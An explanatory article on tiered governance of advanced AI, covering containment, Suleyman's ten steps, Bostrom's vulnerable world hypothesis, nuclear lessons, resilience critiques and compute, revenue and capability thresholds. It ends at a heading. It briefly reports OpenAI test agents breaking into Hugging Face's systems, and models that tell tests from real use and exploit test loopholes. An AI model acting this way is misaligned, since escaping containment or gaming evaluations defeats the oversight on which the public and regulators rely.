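# Governing advanced AI in tiers, from local to global: containment, built-in limits and licensing

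## What tiered governance and containment mean

Under tiered governance of AI, several levels of authority, from cities and states to nations and international bodies, share the job of keeping powerful AI within enforceable limits. Each level, or tier, takes the part that suits its powers. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a survey of the research literature for the Institute for Law & AI, defines the wider field as the study and shaping of "local and global governance systems", including norms, processes and institutions as well as laws.

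Only parts of such a regime exist so far. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary at the start of 2026, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

### Two senses of containment

People use the word "containment" for two different ways of keeping AI within limits. Containing a technology means controlling who may develop it, how far it spreads and what people do with it. Containing a system means limiting what one AI system can reach and do while it runs, for instance by cutting its computer off from the internet. A government could succeed at either and fail at the other. A laboratory may contain its own model perfectly while a dozen competitors distribute equally strong models. A country that lets only two companies build such models has gained little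 if one of the models escapes its test environment.

The現 debate took the word "containment" from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), which his publisher posted online, defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. Suleyman sees a need for it because inventors quickly lose control over what becomes of their inventions. Thomas Edison, for example, built the phonograph so that people could record their thoughts, and to help the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted to play music.

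During the Cold War, the American diplomat George F. Kennan used "containment" for a policy of keeping the Soviet Union behind its borders through hard power and economic and cultural pressure. In *Containment for AI*, an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman (2024) kept the breadth of Kennan's programme but applied it to the balance of power between humans and their tools instead of to a rival state. He had already argued in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023) that sealing a technology in a "magic box" is a tempting idea but suits only extreme cases, such as rogue malware or pathogens. For other cases, he proposed guardrails at different levels.

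Suleyman's definition of containment includes the power to close a technology down, yet in the essay he denies that he wants to stop AI. These positions are consistent if containment means that a society is able to refuse a technology, even though it may never need to.

Engineers at AI companies use "containment" in a sense much closer to the sealed box. Agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards". Monitoring detects worrying behaviour, and alignment makes such behaviour less likely. Containment is the barrier that remains if both fail. OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as security measures that limit what AI systems can access or affect. The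 company now requires stronger isolation, in closed-off environments known as sandboxes, for programs that run code written by its models. It has also designed its network controls so that compromising one program is not enough to reach the internet.

In 2023 Suleyman thought this kind of containment could wait. He was then running Inflection AI, a start-up that planned to train models 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), Rob Wiblin asked him whether he was speeding up the race he wanted to slow. Suleyman answered that the main threat to the nation-state was the proliferation of power, and that he was not in the camp that expects a capable model suddenly "gets out of the box". He expected AI that pursues its own agenda to become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years. About three years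 later OpenAI was hardening its sandboxes against its own models, which is a good reason for a tiered regime to cover the systems themselves as well as their spread.

### Suleyman's ten steps

In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs observe that about three quarters of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* supports the thesis that containment is not possible. But the last chapter sets out ten steps toward containment. Boston's long summary of the book, also titled *The Coming Wave*, reports that Suleyman asks readers to picture these steps as concentric circles. The innermost circle covers the people who work on the technology, and each wider circle includes more of society.

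1. Technical safety: governments and companies pay for far more safety engineering, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits: someone verifies that the safety measures work as their makers intended.
3. Choke points: governments use the narrow places in the hardware supply chain to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: critics of the technology join in building it, so that controls go in from the start.
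5. Businesses: companies adopt corporate forms that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Governments: states build technology themselves, employ well-paid experts of their own, set standards and regulate.
7. Alliances: countries negotiate their generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty and harmonise their laws.
8. Culture: developers admit failures openly and share what they learned from them.
9. Movements: the public demands control of the technology and holds the people in the inner circles to account.
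10. Coherence: everyone involved makes sure that the other nine measures reinforce one another.

Accounts of the book differ on the tenth. Boston gives its heading as "The Narrow Path", Mitcham and Fuchs list it as coherence, and 80,000 Hours describes it as a warning against relying too much on delay. These are probably versions of the same idea. The path runs between chaos and authoritarian control, and a society will not stay on it for long if it relies only on delay or if its measures work against each other.

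Some of the steps are much easier to start than others. An official could begin work on audits or choke points next month, but nobody knows how to create a public movement on demand. Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals naive and single out the Apollo comparison. They use the economist Richard R. Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty, and group an international AI safety programme with poverty, as a "wicked problem of the highest order". That seems fair about the international part but much less so about the engineering, where money does buy researchers and test equipment. Other reviewers had broader doubts. Worley, reviewing *The Coming Wave* for Air University, called most of the steps "largely unattainable", and Huminski (2023), in the *Diplomatic Courier*, suspected that governments might manage to contain only the damage.

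Mitcham and Fuchs also noticed how often Suleyman writes that "we" must do something. Sometimes the word means him and his co-author, and sometimes it means AI researchers, the West or all humanity. Suleyman concedes in the book that no functional "we" exists, and he proposes to build one. Tiered governance is a more ordinary answer to the same problem, since it assigns the tasks to named authorities with legal powers.

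Suleyman sorts his ten steps by who acts, so the circles are not themselves tiers. Only two of the steps are for government, one for states and one for alliances between states. He writes of regulation "on national and supranational levels", but he doesn't specify in the ten steps which government within a country should do what.

### The four tiers

The usual tiers are local, state, national and international. In designing a regime, what each tier alone can do matters more than its size. The United States is a convenient example because its constitution divides power sharply.

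Cities and counties use zoning and building permits to decide whether a company may put a data centre, a warehouse of computers that train and run AI models, on a particular site. Neither Congress nor any treaty body issues these permits for ordinary private land. States give local governments this power and can take it back, but the decision usually stays local.

American states have a general power, called the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress must base each statute on a power listed in the Constitution, such as the regulation of commerce between the states, and a city has only the powers its state gives it. A state legislature can therefore act on a new hazard without a specific grant of authority, which is why states can act early on a technology that Congress has not regulated.

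The U.S. national government controls the border, so it can forbid a company to sell advanced chips abroad, which no state or city may do. Only the national government can sign treaties. It can also override state law in areas where it has authority, so states and cities always have to consider how it might act.

An international body can hold many countries to one rule and send inspectors into all of them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. No country can claim that right over another on its own authority. The body's weakness is that it can inspect only where governments have agreed to let it in.

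Not every country fits the scheme. France has no real equivalent of a US state, and the European Union sits between the two upper tiers because it makes laws that directly bind companies in all its member countries.

If a company wants to train a model more capable than any before it, a county can refuse to host the data centre, but the company will probably try another county. A state can hold the company liable for harm to state residents, wherever the data centre is. The national government can decide which foreign customers get AI chips. None of the three can order a laboratory on another continent to take the same precautions, so governments can only pressure each other or reach agreements.

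### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Current frontier models are general-purpose, meaning they can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to producing computer code. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers need a more precise definition, and the term now has legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers frontier models as defined in a Californian statute, as well as a similar class of models in the EU's AI Act.

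The usual yardstick in law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second without a break would need 10^11 seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. A training run of this size therefore requires a large building, a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips, all of which an outsider can in principle observe and measure. Compute has also tracked progress. It has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But it is a rough guide, because improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, as Bengio and colleagues note.

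Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A developer can keep these on its own servers and let customers send in requests, which allows it to watch for abuse and shut off accounts. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the "open-weight" model, run it in private and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* points out that people who misuse these models are harder to stop and to trace. The two senses of containment are connected here, because a sandbox in the developer's building does not restrict a copy on somebody else's computer.

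Suleyman wants limits on open release for future generations of models, and told Wiblin he did not mean the models of 2023. He accepted the rebuttal that this is like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands, but still thought people had to discuss it. In a passage from the book quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, he admits that holding back proliferation means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and that he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

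A licence is official permission to do something that is illegal without it. The authority that grants it can refuse it, attach conditions or take it away. Licensing is therefore much stronger than a duty to register or to publish a safety plan, which a company meets by filing documents. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman credits "an extremely strict licensing regime" for the safety of modern aircraft and asks governments to license powerful AI on the same model.

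An audit is an outside check of whether a developer does what its own safety plan or the law requires. It can be simple. When Wiblin asked which commitments should become mandatory for AI companies, Suleyman put "scale audits" first, which would require a company to tell the authorities how large its latest model is. Checking safety is harder. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, so an auditor often has a written plan to check a company against. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an auditor who only repeats the developer's tests may miss a dangerous capability.

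Those who run a tiered regime must first decide whether to contain the technology, which models and developers to cover, and what each tier does. They must then set the limits that developers build into their systems and license the people who build, release and audit those systems. Finally, they must coordinate national rules across borders, verify that everyone follows them, and revise them quickly enough to keep up with AI.

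## Deciding whether a technology can and should be contained

The argument for containing a technology has four premises:

1. The technology could cause very great harm.
2. Nobody could repair that harm afterwards.
3. A few people would be enough to cause it.
4. Governments can still limit who gets access.

If all four are true, a society has good reason to limit access in advance. Most technologies don't need such limits. Courts and insurers can cope with car crashes because each crash is small, money makes up for some of the damage, and engineers learn from one crash how to prevent the next. They could not cope this way with a disaster that killed millions at once. The threat of prison would not be enough either, because a few people would go ahead regardless.

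The argument also depends on the assumption that the limits do less harm than they prevent. Opponents of containment mostly dispute this assumption or the premise that governments can limit access.

Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology are unusually hard to contain because of four features, which Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) list in their *Joint Force Quarterly* review of his book. The technologies are asymmetric, so a small group can have a disproportionately large effect. They also evolve very quickly, have a great many uses, and are increasingly autonomous, as with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

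Asymmetry supports the premise that a few people are enough to do harm, and autonomy means that a system might do harm nobody intended. But rapid evolution makes any limit go out of date, and a technology with many uses has many legitimate users who don't want to lose it. The features that make containment desirable therefore also make it difficult. Mitcham and Fuchs note that the book's second-to-last chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". But the need for containment is not evidence that it is possible, so it is best to judge the two separately.

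### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why a society might need containment. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

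Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which he takes to be the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

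He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that members of the apocalyptic residual almost certainly use it | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first survives almost unharmed |
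| 2b | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause the devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

Limiting access works best against Type 1. In Type 2a, the dangerous actors are usually the governments that would impose the limits, so those governments need agreements with each other. In Type 2b, nearly everyone already has access. In Type 0, a well-meaning developer with every permission causes the disaster. A country could therefore keep AI away from every terrorist and still join a reckless race with a rival state. Bostrom concludes that general protection would need both extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between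 them. This is a reason to have more than one tier, though he had much more drastic powers in mind than most designers of AI rules do.

In Type 1, the risk depends heavily on how many people have access to the technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. At a rate of one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 such people. If only 10,000 people had access to the technology, and they were no more dangerous than average, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01.

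But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one attacker destroy civilization or whether it would take thousands, so he treats each order of magnitude in the number of attackers needed as roughly equally likely. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes about 10% of the risk, and if it covers six, about 5%. By the same reasoning, a rule that halves the number of users hardly helps, but one that cuts it from billions to thousands helps a great deal.

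How easy a destructive technology must be to produce before the world counts as vulnerable depends on how much damage one use can do. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they could make only one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. But civilization would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a disease that kills billions after a single release.

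Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. According to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Humanity's survival so far doesn't settle the matter. Bostrom attributes it to luck, but humanity would also have survived if the urn contained no black balls.

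In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability lasts until people can affordably prevent the damage, for example with a protective technology. Whether harm is beyond repair therefore depends partly on the defences a society has built by the time it happens. Opponents of containment want to work on these defences.

### The historical record

Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, from fire to the internet, and argues that all of them spread across the globe. Falling costs explain much of this spread. As a technology gets cheaper, more people use and improve it, which makes it cheaper still. Suleyman argues that the inventors of the atomic bomb eventually had as little power to prevent a nuclear war as Henry Ford had to prevent car crashes.

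The list is weaker evidence than it seems. A technology has to spread widely before anyone calls it general-purpose, so a list of such technologies leaves out any that people managed to hold back. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), an article in the journal *Orbis*, dates efforts to regulate the spread of technologies in peacetime, rather than their use in war, to 1945. If that is right, most of Suleyman's examples come from times when governments seldom tried to stop a technology from spreading, so the list is little evidence of what happens when they do.

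A later attempt to contain encryption software failed completely. The U.S. government restricted exports of the software, proposed a way to read all encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case is evidence against containing software, both because the limits did not hold and because most people are better off without them.

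Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them and that, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other non-state actor ever has. He gives some credit to treaties and efforts against proliferation, but more to physics. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In his "easy nukes" scenario, where bombs can be made from common materials, many cities would burn even if the United States banned nuclear physics and confiscated glass and batteries.

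Even this success is partial, since states have limited the number of actors with nuclear weapons much better than what those actors can do with them. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. Spies helped, but Bostrom writes that the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The two countries' arsenals later peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Suleyman himself, in Boston's summary, considers nuclear containment unsolved because a bad actor might still build or obtain a weapon.

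### Lessons from nuclear weapons

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She found the comparison useful in several ways, even though the technologies differ a great deal.

The nuclear field offers well-developed concepts. Some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, to AI. In their version, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Another group modeled AI development as a combination of an arms race and a patent race, and found that spending on safety can raise the risk because developers then release immature systems sooner.

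Nuclear history also offers warnings. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have surrendered dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. States later agreed on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, after the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. One reviewed work concludes that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be. Another uses the leaks from the Manhattan Project to argue that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because with rivals close behind they would have little time for it.

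The failed plans also make it easier to discuss similarly ambitious ideas for AI, because serious people once proposed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

The most practical lesson is to control physical inputs. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments may be able to control them somewhat as they control uranium. But chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect. Publishing a model's weights also has no nuclear counterpart.

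The studies in the review mostly agree on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is software, so inspectors have less to look for. It develops faster than treaty bodies can respond. Private companies lead the research, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Countries also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the bombing of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain to everyone. For these reasons, many of the studies advise against simply copying the International Atomic Energy Agency.

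Hatz defends the nuclear analogy for AI, but her review left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in depth, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Researchers who thought the analogy was hopeless had less reason to write a study that qualified for inclusion, so the review is a better guide to how people use the analogy than to how often it misleads them.

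### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made perhaps the fullest case against limiting access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society so that shocks do less damage, wherever they come from.

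Skeptics argue that nobody could enforce nonproliferation for long. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and a state or a rich company can easily afford to train one. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more computers, and enforcement would become increasingly draconian.

Critics also think that limits make society fragile. When many applications depend on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every application that uses it, as the writers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on keeping a model's weights secret has few other protections if someone steals them. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs.

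Their last objection, one of principle, is that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count estimates of catastrophic risk from AI among such beliefs. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. Experts' estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude.

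That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't justify waiting in every case. Good statistics about an unprecedented disaster become available only after it has happened. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The liberal principle still puts the burden of proof on those who want limits, and they should have to show more than that a disaster is conceivable.

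In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked to some extent because uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI has no equivalent, they write, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. Governments would also have to extend the restrictions to each new digital technology, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

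They would put the effort into defences. Against cyberattacks, they recommend paying people who report flaws and using AI to test the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They point out that freely available software tools have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did. Against biological attacks, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials.

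Some downstream controls are close to containment. A company that refuses to sell certain DNA sequences is limiting access at a choke point. Bostrom similarly proposes that a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Supporters of containment and of downstream controls agree that some limits are necessary but disagree about where to put them. Narayanan and Kapoor put them near the harmful act, where they burden fewer uninvolved people. This is a good rule of thumb, but it only works if there is something downstream to control, such as the physical materials needed to make a pathogen. A cyberattack requires little more than a computer and an internet connection.

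Their claim about time can also support the other side. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees with them that nonproliferation is the wrong goal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian. *Helen Toner*, an interview with her on The Cognitive Revolution, describes such a buffer as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Limits on access can lengthen this time, even if they eventually fail. A few months help a hospital a lot, but only if it uses them to repair its software.

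Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the U.S. federal government is not known for doing these things well. Their preferred policy therefore depends on institutions that have so far neglected it. Even partial defences protect some people, though, which may not be true of a partly enforced ban on a model that anyone can copy.

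The deeper disagreement is about how powerful AI will become. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems adequately without aligning them. If AI Futures Project is right, defenders may not have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of the measures they propose, including open model releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

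A society can limit the spread of a technology and adapt to it at the same time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) agree that limiting the spread of AI gets less feasible as more developers appear, and that it impedes good uses as well as bad ones. But they propose adaptation as a complement to such limits. That seems the most reasonable position for capabilities that could do irreparable harm, because restrictions that fail after a year are still useful if people have built defences in the meantime.

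### The danger of concentrated power

Some opponents of containment worry more about it succeeding than failing, because whoever decides who may use a powerful technology also has great power and may abuse it.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what it would take to stop a Type 1 technology that had already spread. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers at monitoring stations send the police if they see something suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of such powers because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence as an endorsement. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more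 of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

The officials who would gain the powers would also help to decide whether they were "truly" necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor see a direct conflict between controlling a superintelligent AI, which would call for central authority, and defending against people who use AI for terrorism, to undermine democracy or to exploit others, which calls for keeping power and resources widely spread. They worry more about such people than about superintelligent AI, and they doubt that a compromise would work.

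Khooshabeh and Underwood think that Suleyman relies too much on the nation-state. If almost anyone can eventually use Chinese or American advances, no country can contain them alone, so containment has to be international and states have to give up some sovereignty. Mitcham and Fuchs call the policy proposals the most "provocative and problematic" part of Suleyman's book. They wonder whether anyone can imagine the European Union or the United States as a model for a global commonwealth, and they doubt that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI projects everywhere. They also ask whether Suleyman himself suffers from "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from bad news that he accuses others of.

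The power needed to contain a technology depends on how many people regulators have to watch. Rules for a few companies with enormous data centres intrude very little on everyone else. Mass surveillance becomes tempting only after a dangerous capability has reached millions of people, so early limits on developers may be the way to avoid it. Governments should abandon a limit once enforcing it would require them to watch ordinary citizens.

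The other reply is to divide the power, so that different authorities write the rules, grant the licences and hear appeals. This makes it harder for any of them to favour its friends. Tiers can help, but only if the authorities at each tier are independent enough to disagree with one another. This doesn't solve the international problem, and Mitcham and Fuchs are right that nobody has yet built the necessary institutions. Their absence is a reason to doubt promises of complete containment, but it doesn't justify rejecting limits that one country can enforce on its own.

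### A test for a given capability

"AI" is too broad a thing to contain or release. The premises work better as questions about one capability at a time:

1. Severity: how much harm could one successful use do?
2. Reversibility: could people stop or repair the harm after it began?
3. Number of actors: how many people would have to take part?
4. Choke point: is there a step that the users cannot avoid and that few suppliers control?

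The case for containing a technology is strong when a few people could use it to cause severe, irreversible harm and there is a choke point. Without a choke point, governments have to rely on defences and policing. If the harm is limited or reversible, ordinary law is usually enough.

AI that helps people make biological weapons could, in the worst case, contribute to enormous harm. Nobody can recall a contagious disease once it is spreading, although vaccines and drugs can reduce the number of deaths. A small team might be enough to carry out an attack, but it is less certain how much AI would help them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In another study, a model without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps toward a weapon. Earlier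 studies had found little or no effect, and a would-be attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

The two possible choke points are the AI models and DNA synthesis. Developers can restrict what their own models do, but many specialised biological AI tools are already out of their control. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. DNA synthesis is the better choke point because an attacker who wants a modified pathogen will most likely need synthetic DNA, whichever AI model gave the advice. The capability passes the test for containment. A government should screen DNA orders first and restrict the most capable models as a second barrier.

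The result is different for persuasive text. In an experiment with 25,982 participants, AI-written text shifted opinions on policy issues by about 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for human-written text. But by early 2026 there was little evidence that AI-written text had much effect outside the laboratory. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, and getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it.

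The harm is also more reversible in most cases. In another study, conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months. Such conversations can therefore correct false beliefs as well as create them. Some harm cannot be undone, however. Some people have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, though investigations into these cases were still under way. One person can produce propaganda, but it causes a disaster only if it reaches many readers.

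Any competent language model can write persuasively, including models that people run on their own computers, so governments have no good point at which to control the writing itself. Social media platforms control some of the distribution, which makes them a better target for rules. Labelling text as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Persuasive text therefore does not meet the test for containment, and laws on fraud, election interference and chatbot safety suit it better than limits on access to models. This could change, because one study found that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and developers can also train models specifically to persuade. Even then, a government would find it hard to restrict the skill without also restricting AI tutors, which need to persuade students that they have made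 mistakes.

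## Choosing which models and developers the rules cover

A government that has decided to contain a dangerous capability must define in law who has to take precautions. Most of the dangerous models do not exist yet, so lawmakers can't list them by name. Instead, they base the rules on how much computation went into a model, how much money its developer earns or spends, what the model can do, or what people use it for.

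OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested international oversight for every project above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", and no licences or audits for projects below it. Most of the difficulty is in choosing between these two criteria, because people worry about capability, but compute is much easier to measure.

### Training compute

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan has since announced changes to the bill but had not released the full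 revised text by late November. California's frontier AI law also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would exceed the EU threshold in twelve days.

A developer plans how much compute a training run will use, so it knows in advance whether a rule will apply. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure against its own records. Outsiders can often estimate it too, because training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens but used only 37 billion of the model's parameters per token, so the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

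The European threshold therefore covers Meta's Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek's V3, which came out five months later. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most tests. The rules can thus cover a wasteful developer's mediocre model but not an efficient developer's better one.

Developers can also stay below the threshold on purpose. One might stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations, or train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation). Another might start from somebody else's open-weight model, so the law has to specify whether the original developer's operations count. The threshold can also miss specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because these can be dangerous at a fraction of a chatbot's size.

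### Revenue and spending

California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and federal proposals use the same figure. A revenue threshold is the easiest test to enforce because accountants and tax authorities already check revenue. It also spares small companies paperwork they can't afford.

A revenue threshold identifies developers that can afford to comply, but it can miss dangerous ones. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A state laboratory may never have customers, and a company that gives away its models may earn little from them. A large company could also move its research into a small subsidiary, so California counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together. Revenue alone would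 cover large companies that don't develop advanced AI, such as supermarket chains, so lawmakers combine it with a compute threshold.

Spending is a better guide to what a laboratory is building, because even a laboratory without customers has to pay for chips. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. But the same training run costs less every year as chips improve, and a company that owns its chips can dispute what an hour of their use is worth.

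### Measured capability

The most direct test is to give the model tasks and see whether it can do them. The developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator can do this. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

"Could not rule out" is a strict standard because it covers a model unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If a rule covered only models that had demonstrated the capability in a test, a developer could avoid it by testing badly, for example by giving the model too little time or no tools. Bad testing doesn't help a developer avoid the stricter standard, but that standard also covers harmless models whenever the evidence is unclear, which is often. Models can do very well on difficult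 tasks and fail at simpler ones, and Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests, so a high score may also overstate what a model can do.

Capability tests also come too late to decide who must ask permission before training a model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often discover what a new model can do only after they have built it. A regulator can still use the test results to decide who may release a model.

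Another option is to measure a model's capability relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition never goes out of date, but a model is no longer covered once it falls more than a year behind, even if it is just as dangerous as before. The definition works better for unknown dangers, which are most likely to appear first in the newest models, than for known ones such as help with making a pathogen.

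### Intended use

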